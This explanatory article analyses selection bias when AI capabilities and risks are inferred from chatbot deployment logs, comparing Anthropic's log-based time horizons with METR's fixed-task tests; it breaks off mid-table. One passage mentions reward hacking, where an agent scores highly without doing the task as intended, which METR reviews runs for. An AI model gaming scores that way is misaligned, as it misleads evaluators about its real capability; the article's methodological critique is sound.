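# Selection bias in inferring AI capabilities and risks from deployment logs

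## How a task becomes a record in a deployment log

A deployment log is a stored record of real users' interactions with a released AI model, along with any labels added later, such as the topic of a conversation or whether the model completed the task. The firms that run popular chatbots hold the largest logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people were sending OpenAI's chatbot 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Economists use such logs to estimate which occupations AI affects, and AI companies cite them as evidence of what their models can do, how reliably they do it and how often harm follows.

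Deployment logs are appealing because users bring real tasks. In a fixed-task evaluation, the evaluator decides which tasks the model attempts, so the tasks are only as realistic as the evaluator can make them. But users also decide which tasks to bring, which model to use and whether to come back, and they do not decide at random. The resulting error is selection bias, which arises when the chance that a case enters the record depends on the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. If people mostly give a chatbot the tasks they expect it to manage, its success rate in the log will exceed its success rate over all the tasks they have.

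### Capability, reliability and hazard

How much this matters depends on the claim. A claim's target population is the full set of tasks, users or situations it is about, and claims about capability, reliability and hazard have different target populations.

Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well. The target population is attempts at a specified kind of task, each made with a competent request, the right tools and enough tries. Most logged requests don't meet these conditions. A long run of failures may therefore reflect hurried users, though a single logged success is good evidence that the model can do the task at least once.

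Reliability is how often a model succeeds on a stated population of tasks, and how much selection matters depends on that population. A product's log contains nearly all the requests that users sent to it last month, so selection is a minor worry for claims about those requests. It is a larger worry for claims about all the tasks in an accountant's working week, because the log contains only the tasks that accountants chose to bring to the product.

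Hazard is the chance and severity of harm from a model's behaviour or misuse. The target population for estimating it must include rare situations, people who hide what they are doing, and conditions that have not yet occurred. Ordinary conversations are weak evidence about these, even if a company stores many of them.

### The chain of filters

A bookkeeper at a small firm might have to match a year of supplier invoices against the bank statements. That job counts towards a published success rate only if it passes a series of filters, most of which the analyst can't see. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts terms from survey methodology to describe such problems on online platforms. It separates errors of representation, which concern the people and activity that the data cover, from errors of measurement, which concern whether a label captures what the researcher wants to know.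 Nearly all the filters below affect representation, but the last step, grading, affects measurement.

The bookkeeper must first use the product. Yin and Ogut (*Who Uses AI?*, 2026) compared conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to US employment figures. Conversations that matched computer and mathematical occupations made up 32% of consumer use, against 3.4% of jobs. Food preparation accounted for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs. All nonusers' tasks drop out at this stage, including those the model would have done well.

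Then the bookkeeper has to think the job worth trying. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) says this decision depends on the user's judgment about what will work, the effort of setting up the problem, and the time the user would save. Users therefore leave out tasks that look hopeless or too small to be worth explaining. In a shorter summary of the report, Anthropic calls this "selection bias" and says it is upward, since users bring tasks they are more confident will work. That is plausible as a general tendency, but the bias can also go the other way. A bookkeeper who matches the routine entries by hand and sends the chatbot only the forty that do not reconcile is giving it a harder sample than the job as a whole.

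Many products offer several models. If the bookkeeper picks a cheap, fast one, the job enters only that model's log. Each model's log therefore lacks the tasks that users sent to other models, whether from the same company or a competitor.

The wording of the request also matters, because the request is the model's only access to the task. If the bookkeeper pastes in the invoices but forgets the bank statements, the log will record a failure that a better request would have avoided, and it won't show how the model would have performed under other wordings. Anthropic estimated the years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' prompts and Claude's replies, and found that the two estimates correlate at above 0.92 across countries and across US states. It infers that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers only to sophisticated prompts. Harder subjects would also raise both estimates,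 so the correlation probably overstates the effect of wording.

A safety system may then refuse or block the request. Invoice matching seldom triggers a refusal or block, but a question about how a supplier's fraud worked might. The refusal may stay in the log, but the log won't show what the model would otherwise have produced, and people who expect a refusal may never ask. People who prepare datasets often remove more material. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), its 4.8M release consists of the 3.20 million conversations that remained after 1.54 million toxic ones were removed. The removed conversations made up nearly a third of the total and were the most relevant to a study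 of hazard.

The bookkeeper may also give up. Abandoning a conversation halfway leaves a record with no clear outcome, and cancelling the account leaves no later records. Logs of business use may not show the outcome even when the customer persists. In Anthropic's data from its programming interface, which other firms' software uses to call Claude, each record contains one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and doesn't include how the session ended.

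Rules on data use then exclude more records. Chatterji and colleagues left out people who had opted out of model training, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, deactivated and banned accounts, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. They also left out the business, enterprise and education plans, so if the bookkeeper's employer pays for one of those, the invoices are missing from the data. Defaults vary by company. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes OpenAI as training on the data of free and Plus subscribers unless they opt out, Google as training on free users' prompts but not those of paying users, and Anthropic as having switched in September 2025 to using consumer data unless the user opts out. If two companies apply their training rules to research, their data will therefore be missing different people. Users with confidential material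 have the most reason to opt out, which would especially reduce the records from law, medicine and finance.

Sampling comes next. For its January report, Anthropic drew one million consumer conversations and one million interface records from a single week in November 2025. A random sample that large adds little error to an average, but the exclusions add more. To protect privacy, Anthropic's system suppressed any cell of the results, such as one task in one country, that fell below 15 conversations and five accounts, which removes rare tasks. For its geographic analysis, the company also dropped conversations its systems had flagged as possible safety violations, and traffic from virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

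Finally, a person or a model has to grade the result. Anthropic had Claude judge whether Claude had succeeded. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to judge whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and of WildChat had completed their tasks, then compared its labels with those of two human annotators. The humans agreed with each other on 62% of the sampled conversations, while the model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. After correcting for the sample's excess of unusual labels, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated the model's agreement with the annotators at 72% and 81%. They also found that many WildChat conversations labeled "incomplete" contained no task because the user had typed little more than "Hi". Grading errors like these would remain even in a perfectly random sample.

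### Selection bias, confounding, survivorship and missing data

Selection bias is one of four recurring terms that writers on such problems often use loosely. It concerns who or what gets into the data. Suppose an analyst estimates a model's accuracy on tax questions from its chat log, but people with complicated taxes ask an accountant instead. The estimate is too high for tax questions in general, even though the analyst made no comparison between groups.

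Confounding can distort a comparison even in a log that contains every session and so has no selection bias. It occurs when some factor affects both the choice being compared and the outcome. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, its tool for programmers, with its chat product and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The model had more freedom to decide for itself in Claude Code sessions, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. But 54% of those sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's name for its more capable models, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so the choice of model could explain the gap. Anthropic therefore compared only sessions on Sonnet, another of its models, and still found a difference of 0.26 points. This removes much of the concern about the choice of model, but other possible confounders remain, such as who chooses a programming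 tool in the first place.

Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises when people or cases that dropped out are no longer observed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the chat histories of 300 volunteers, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This requirement excluded people who tried ChatGPT, got poor answers and left. It suits a study of how long-term users change, but success rates from this group would overstate how well ChatGPT works for everyone who tries it. Survivorship bias can also make it look as if users improve with practice. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy Copilot users complete more tasks than light users, but when they followed individuals over six months, task completion rose by only 0 to 2%. The people who became heavy users already behaved differently near the start, so a comparison of experienced users with newcomers would have mistaken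 this early difference for an effect of experience.

Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, a company might count a coding answer as a success or a failure only when the user reports back, while users whose program crashes close the window without reporting. Their outcomes are then missing because the answers failed. This is harder to correct than a gap that depends only on something the log records, such as the user's language. An analyst can correct that kind of gap by reweighting the remaining records, but nothing in this log shows how many failures went unreported.

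### The size of the error

A short identity gives the error exactly. Let Y be the outcome of a task if the model were to attempt it, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let S be 1 if the task ends up as a graded record in the log and 0 if it does not. Then E[Y] is the true success rate over the target population, E[Y|S=1] is the success rate in the log, and P(S=1) is the share of tasks that reach the log. The identity is

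E[Y|S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y,S) / P(S=1)

The logged success rate is E[YS]/P(S=1), where Y is 1 if a task succeeds and S is 1 if it is on record. This is the share of all tasks that are both successful and on record, divided by the share on record. The covariance of Y and S is E[YS] − E[Y]P(S=1). Dividing it by P(S=1) gives the logged rate minus the true rate, E[Y].

The error in the logged success rate equals the covariance between succeeding and being on record, divided by the share of tasks on record. If success has nothing to do with whether a task reaches the log, the covariance is zero and the logged rate is right on average, however small the log. The logged rate is too high if tasks that are likely to succeed are also more likely to reach the log, and it may be too low if users mainly bring tasks they cannot do themselves. For a given covariance, the error grows as the share on record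 shrinks. No one can compute the covariance from the log alone, because Y is unknown for every task that nobody brought.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published the same result in 2018 in terms of correlation. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) writes the error of a sample average as the product of the correlation between the outcome and being on record, the square root of (N − n)/n, and the standard deviation of the outcome, where N is the population size and n is the sample size. The identity holds for any sample. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling helps because it reduces the correlation to roughly the order of one over the square root of N.

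Without random sampling, even a tiny correlation between what is being measured and who gets recorded makes estimates much less accurate when the population is large. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the example of surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and having a response recorded was about −0.005, yet it left 2.3 million responses no more accurate for Trump's vote share than a simple random sample of about 400 people who answered fully and truthfully. Yin and Ogut similarly point out that more conversations from the same chatbot platform make the estimate for that platform more precise, but the estimate still describes only that platform's users.

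### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose the target population is 1,000 tasks, of which 600 are easy and 400 are hard. A model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 540 plus 120 tasks, so its true success rate is 66%. Users can roughly tell which tasks are hard, and they bring the model 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. Later the company releases a better model that succeeds on half of the hard tasks. Users notice and start bringing it 60% of the hard tasks.

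| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| First model: true success rate | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| First model: tasks in the log | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| First model: successes in the log | 432 | 12 | 444 (85%) |
| Better model: true success rate | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Better model: tasks in the log | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| Better model: successes in the log | 432 | 120 | 552 (77%) |

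For the first model, the covariance is 0.444 − 0.66 × 0.52, or about 0.101. Dividing by 0.52 gives an error of 19 percentage points, the difference between 66% and 85%. For the better model, the covariance is 0.552 − 0.74 × 0.72, or about 0.019, and dividing by 0.72 gives an error of under 3 points.

So true success rose by 8 points while logged success fell by nearly 9. An analyst who compared the two logs would conclude that the model had got worse, even though the second log is much closer to the truth than the first. Anthropic warns that a more capable model may not show better results in its own data, because users may respond by bringing harder versions of similar tasks.

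An analyst who could sort the tasks by difficulty would avoid this error, because the logged success rate at each difficulty level is correct: 12 of 40 hard tasks is 30%, and 120 of 240 is 50%. This works because the example assumes that users can tell hard tasks from easy ones but cannot make finer distinctions. If they could also predict which hard tasks the first model would solve, all 40 they brought might be among the 120 it can solve. The log would then show 472 successes out of 520, or 91%, including a perfect score on hard tasks, even though the model fails 70% of all hard tasks.

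## Success rates and task lengths in usage logs compared with fixed-task tests

Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index compared the company's usage data with a well-known fixed-task evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert about two hours. In Anthropic's logs from November 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 handled most of the traffic, the 50% point was about 3.5 hours for the company's programming interface (API) and about 19 hours for Claude.ai, its chat product. METR and Anthropic arrived at their figures in very different ways, so the gap alone doesn't show that ordinary users were getting far more out of the model than METR's test did.

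### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR took tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter ones. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

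METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, these people have about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then runs the model six times on each task, scores the results automatically and fits a curve of this form:

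P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success (its 50% horizon), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take experts that long. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If users learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes and brought only those, their logs would show near-perfect success at a length where METR measured about 50%.

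The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

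### How Anthropic estimated a horizon from its logs

Anthropic had no timed human attempts or answer keys. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) describe their method in the full January report, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They had Claude read each transcript, estimate how long a competent professional would need without AI, and judge whether Claude had completed the task. Claude also matched the transcripts to entries in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They then averaged the success rate and estimated human time for each O*NET task that appeared at least 100 times, and fitted a straight line to those averages.

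On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, well within the range of task lengths in the data. Success fell much more slowly on Claude.ai, where Appel and colleagues put the 50% point at 19 hours by "extrapolating using the linear fit". Anthropic's shorter summary includes the 19-hour figure but not the fact that it was extrapolated.

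| | METR's test | API log | Claude.ai log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | METR | Mostly businesses | Mostly consumers |
| Source of human times | Timed experts, for most tasks | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates |
| Judge of success | Automatic scoring | Claude | Claude |
| What counts as one attempt | A full run without human help | One request and one reply | A whole conversation |
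| 50% point for Sonnet 4.5 | About 2 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 19 hours, extrapolated |

The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai depends heavily on the slope of the fitted line. The average Claude.ai conversation involved an estimated 3.1 hours of human work and had a 67% success rate. A straight line from that point reaches 50% at 19 hours if success falls by about 1.1 percentage points per hour, but at about 14 hours if it falls by 1.5 points per hour, and before 12 hours if it falls by 2. These figures are rough because Anthropic fitted its line to averages for O*NET tasks, not to single conversations. Success also need not keep falling in a straight line, and in METR's curve it does not.

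### Why the logs gave longer times than the test

Appel and colleagues emphasize task selection more than any other explanation. They suggest that API customers pick tasks that suit automation, while Claude.ai users pick tasks that benefit from going back and forth. They do not estimate the size of this effect, and the log alone is not enough to do so.

Some of the difference may come from the mix of tasks rather than from users choosing tasks they think Claude can manage. METR's tests mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas people use Claude.ai for many other kinds of work too. Claude's own assessments put its success rate at 61% in conversations about developing and debugging software, which averaged 3.3 hours of estimated human work. That is six percentage points below the rate for all conversations, though the average task length was almost the same.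 A log of only software tasks would probably have given a shorter time horizon.

Claude.ai users can also split work into steps, checking each reply, correcting mistakes and deciding what to ask for next. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could divide them up. But if a Claude.ai user breaks a ten-hour job into ten requests, Anthropic's method may record a single success on a ten-hour task. That success is useful evidence of what a person can get done with Claude, but poor evidence of how long Claude can work alone, because the user did the planning and caught the errors.

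Consistent with this explanation, Claude classified 67% of Claude.ai conversations as successful, compared with 49% of records from Anthropic's API. But the tasks also differed, with computer and mathematical work making up 52% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of going back and forth. Claude may also mark an API record as unfinished because the record holds only one step of a job that later succeeded.

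Lenient grading could explain the whole difference between the API log and METR's test. A model that grades a transcript can see the conversation but often not what happened next, so it may count code as a success even though the code fails when someone runs it. Appel and colleagues checked Claude's labels against a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts in which users had given feedback, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They found that Claude's labels matched human ratings better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked an elaborate one. They describe the labels as directionally accurate rather than exact.

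Claude's grades need only be directionally accurate to show that longer tasks fail more often, but finding the task length at which success falls to 50% requires more precise grades. On the API, success falls by roughly three percentage points per hour until it reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. If Claude's grades were five points too generous at every length, the true 50% point would be about two hours, the same as METR's. An error of that size would not be surprising, given how often Hicke and Tomlinson's model grader disagreed with human annotators. Claude could equally have been too strict, in which case the true gap between the API and METR figures would be wider.

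The last explanation is aggregation. A single O*NET task, such as modifying software to correct errors, covers both a one-line fix and the overhaul of a large codebase, so its average hides most of the variation in length. Claude's time estimates can also be wrong. If Claude misjudges how long a whole type of task takes, averaging more conversations doesn't correct the error, and such errors tend to flatten the fitted line. On Claude.ai, where average success is well above 50%, a flatter line reaches 50% at a longer task length.

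The choice of what to average matters even more for the API. The average API record involved 1.7 hours of estimated human work and had a 49% success rate. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to the individual records would pass through that point. If success falls with length, the line would cross 50% below 1.7 hours, which is less than half of Anthropic's figure and slightly below METR's. The result probably differs from Anthropic's because a few very common tasks dominate the records, while a line fitted across O*NET tasks gives rare and common tasks more equal weight. Either choice is defensible, but the API log shows a longer horizon than METR's test only when the line is fitted across O*NET tasks.

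The gap between 2 and 3.5 hours is too small to interpret. The direction of the gap between 2 and 19 hours is probably real, but the data can't show how much each of the four explanations contributes to it. Anthropic could make progress on this by having the model attempt a random sample of the logged tasks without the user's help and asking people to check the results.

### Turn durations and the "deployment overhang"

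A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gave usage figures that seemed to show the opposite. It reports the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic compares a figure of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours.

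The 42 minutes are how long the model runs, while METR's five hours are how long a human would need for the task. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. An agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would explain the discrepancy. A task can also take many turns, because a turn ends whenever Claude asks a question. Turn length is measured whether or not the model succeeds, while METR's horizon depends on success. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them.

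It nevertheless concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It gives two other reasons. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas Anthropic would expect jumps at each model release if capability alone were responsible. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

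Smooth growth in turn length is weak evidence for an overhang. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users don't all switch models on release day, so a sudden gain in capability could still look gradual. The mix of users was also changing. Anthropic suggests that the longest turns became shorter after mid-January partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people moved from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, turn length can change substantially without a change in the model.

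In the staff figures, people intervened less as Claude succeeded more. Better models would produce both changes, and so would staff learning to write better instructions. Neither change shows what would have happened if staff had intervened less with the same model. Some interventions were probably necessary, because 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users supplied missing technical context or corrections. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, the short turns don't reflect unused capability.

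A modest version of the overhang claim is still plausible. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, and experienced users turn this off more often, which suggests that some newcomers supervise more than they need to. A proper test would randomly assign similar tasks to closer or looser supervision and compare the results.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes nearly the opposite, that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam puts that at 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

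Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure, which METR did not measure, from an index of benchmark scores. When Naam matches the estimates to the specific models used inside the companies, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Employees also choose which tasks to give an agent, and some of those tasks may be impossible for anyone. An internal log with many such tasks would understate a model's capability, an objection that Naam's article discusses.

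For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from its researchers. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, so the results probably overrepresent clear-cut tasks, whose outcomes are easier to determine.

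*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). With differences this large, the overall success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over.

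The 46% also shows that a log can give a lower figure than a test. METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, but months later OpenAI's agents were still below 50% on research tasks of two to four hours. The models and tasks differ, so the size of the gap has no precise meaning, but using Anthropic's comparison to adjust OpenAI's figures would move them in the wrong direction.

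### Selection inside fixed-task tests

The tests may be part of the reason. Evaluators who choose the tasks themselves avoid selection by users, but they still need tasks they can score and time. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Naam calls this a selection bias toward "cut and dry" tasks. METR's own findings support the criticism. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks, which code can pass even if it needs rewriting before a team would use it.

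In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, even as some of their other abilities kept improving exponentially.

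Selection also affects the human times in METR's test, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts, a form of survivorship bias. People failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or reaching an eight-hour limit, according to a review of METR's paper on the blog emptysqua.re. Suppose three experts try a task. One finishes in two hours, and the others give up after six and eight. METR's method gives the task a length of two hours. If the other two would have needed at least as long as they spent, the geometric mean for all three would be at least 4.6 hours.

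METR's estimates understate models' horizons because METR files hard tasks under lengths that are too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So this bias matters for comparing METR's two-hour figure with one from a log, but much less for estimating how fast models are improving. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

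Another feature of METR's method has the opposite effect. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and they take longer than a professional who already knows the project. A "two-hour" task might therefore take the person who normally does it much less time. Anthropic had Claude estimate the time a "competent professional" would need, so task lengths in the two studies may not be quite comparable.

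Fixed-task tests are also weak on long tasks, which are expensive to create and time. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its test from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even this set soon had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March after she joined METR, gives the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She notes that METR has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long they take humans. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

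### What a recorded success shows, and what a missing task does not

Selection bias distorts success rates, but if someone verifies that a model did a ten-hour task, the model can do at least that task under those conditions, no matter how unusual the user was or how many failures went unrecorded. One well-documented success can therefore be better evidence that a model can do something at all than an average over a million conversations.

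Success is difficult to verify in both fixed-task tests and usage logs. An automatic score can record a false success if an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, so METR reviews runs for this behavior, called reward hacking. In its study of agents, Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it believed that many apparent thefts of data were really security evaluations. Judging Claude's ability from logs also requires establishing how much the user contributed. If the user found the crucial idea and Claude wrote it up, the log is evidence only that Claude can do the writing.

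A task's absence from a log is much weaker evidence about what a model can do. Perhaps nobody thought to try the task, or the people who tried it used another product. Privacy rules can also hide it. When Anthropic groups similar requests in its Economic Index, it reports only groups with at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts, so a task that 200 people did successfully every day would not appear as a group of its own. The log may also be out of date. Just after collecting its November data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which has more than twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon on METR's test.

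A failure in a fixed-task evaluation is better evidence of inability, because the evaluator knows that the model tried. But it shows only that the model failed with particular tools, instructions and limits on computation. METR therefore tries different software setups on a separate, smaller set of tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. Even after these checks, a model that failed could succeed with a better setup or a few more attempts.

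## Which users, platforms and ratings the logs count

In February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a higher share of successful conversations than newer users. Anthropic's March Economic Index report put the gap at about 5 percentage points, with Claude judging which conversations succeeded. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice. But the same gap would appear if early adopters were more skilled from the start, or if people who got poor results had stopped using Claude before February.

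### What the controls compare

The 5-point gap is a raw difference between two groups that bring different tasks. Conversations about AI research, revising manuscripts and startup fundraising tend to come from long-standing users, while newer users more often ask for haikus, sports scores and party food. When Anthropic compared the groups within narrow types of task, such as valuing specific companies, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also held constant the model, the user's country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

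These controls rule out the simplest alternative, that long-standing users just bring easier types of task, but users with the same type of task can still differ. Of two people valuing the same company, one may paste in clean accounts and notice an absurd growth rate, while the other does neither. If long-standing users were already that careful when they signed up, the gap reflects who adopted Claude early rather than practice. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may differ in this way, and that its data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

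A gap of this size could arise just because some users leave. Suppose half of a group of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half, with the same tasks, succeed in 55%, so the group averages 65%. Six months later, 70% of the more successful half and 30% of the less successful half still use the product. Those who remain average 69%, 4 points higher, although nobody has improved.

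Logs can also understate how much users learn if skilled users leave the platform. Anthropic reports that coding work has been moving from Claude.ai to its API, through which Claude Code runs. If the most skilled programmers moved first, the long-standing users still on Claude.ai would look less successful, on average, than everyone who joined when they did.

### Following users who stay and users who leave

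Records of the same people over time can separate some of these explanations. In the Copilot records that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, completion barely rose for individual users but rose about three times as much across all users, because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. They used Copilot for more complex work than earlier users had. At Anthropic, newer users were more casual. Comparing users by length of membership could therefore understate learning on Copilot and overstate it on Anthropic's product.

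The Copilot result doesn't rule out learning among Claude users. It comes from 2024, when the product and its users were different, and it relies on unreliable completion labels. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that individual users may change in opposite ways, and those changes can cancel out in an average.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found similarly fixed habits in WildChat. They separated the task from the phrasing around it in the opening requests of about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users. Users settled on their phrasing within a handful of sessions, and wording they had used early on recurred 5 to 50 times more often. People who varied their phrasing more at the start also kept using the service for longer. An early difference like this makes the users who remain unrepresentative of everyone who started. However, the researchers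 did not measure whether varied phrasing got better answers, and they say their data can't support causal claims. They also left out anyone with three or fewer sessions, which removes the people who gave up soonest.

*State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found high turnover in most groups of new users and lasting loyalty in only a few early ones. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back, including a group that started with its R1 model in April 2025 and returned around the third month. A month's absence therefore doesn't reliably show that someone has left for good. Retention figures also don't show why users leave, which might be because a competitor is cheaper rather than because they got bad answers.

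Some evidence suggests that less skilled users give up sooner, at least within a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. If novices also leave the product at a similarly higher rate than other users, the remaining users will look more expert each month. However, Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make a competent person look like a novice.

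A company that keeps account histories could measure survivorship directly by grading the first conversations of everyone who signed up in a given month and checking whether those who later left had done worse at the same tasks than those who stayed. It could then track whether those who stayed improve, but because the models improve too, it would need to compare these users each month with newcomers using the same model. Zhu and colleagues found that users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting with their phrasing again, so a new model can change users' habits as well as the success rate. Comparing users with newcomers would still not show whether practice caused any improvement, because people who practise more may be more motivated. To test that, the company could offer training to a random half of its new users.

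### Separating an occupation's tasks from a platform's users

Similar problems arise when economists use logs to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or help with. One such score, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combines ratings of whether a language model could help with each task with the share of Claude conversations about that occupation's work. Yin and Ogut argue that this mixes two things, the content of the job and the make-up of Claude's user base. They write the score for an occupation as

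measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + task selection + noise

Here ψ is the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of jobs. From the figures given earlier, ψ is about 9 for computer and mathematical occupations and about 0.08 for food preparation. The task-selection term covers differences between the tasks workers in an occupation bring to the platform and all the tasks they do at work.

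Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of platform matters by running the same regression ten times, changing only the exposure score. The scores came from several releases of Anthropic's data, covering both Claude.ai and the API, and from Microsoft Copilot. The employment data were 13.1 million US household survey records from 2015 to 2024. Each regression estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. All ten showed a relative decline, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed had a relative decline of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest Claude.ai data and 0.22 points with the latest.

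Yin and Ogut also built the combined score separately from Claude.ai and API conversations, and got estimates of opposite sign. They emphasize this reversal, but the positive API estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates show that the result is unstable, and they are weak evidence that exposure to business use of AI raises employment.

To remove the effect of the user base, Yin and Ogut replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of US jobs.

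| Change for one standard deviation more exposure | Platform weights | Workforce weights | Reduction |
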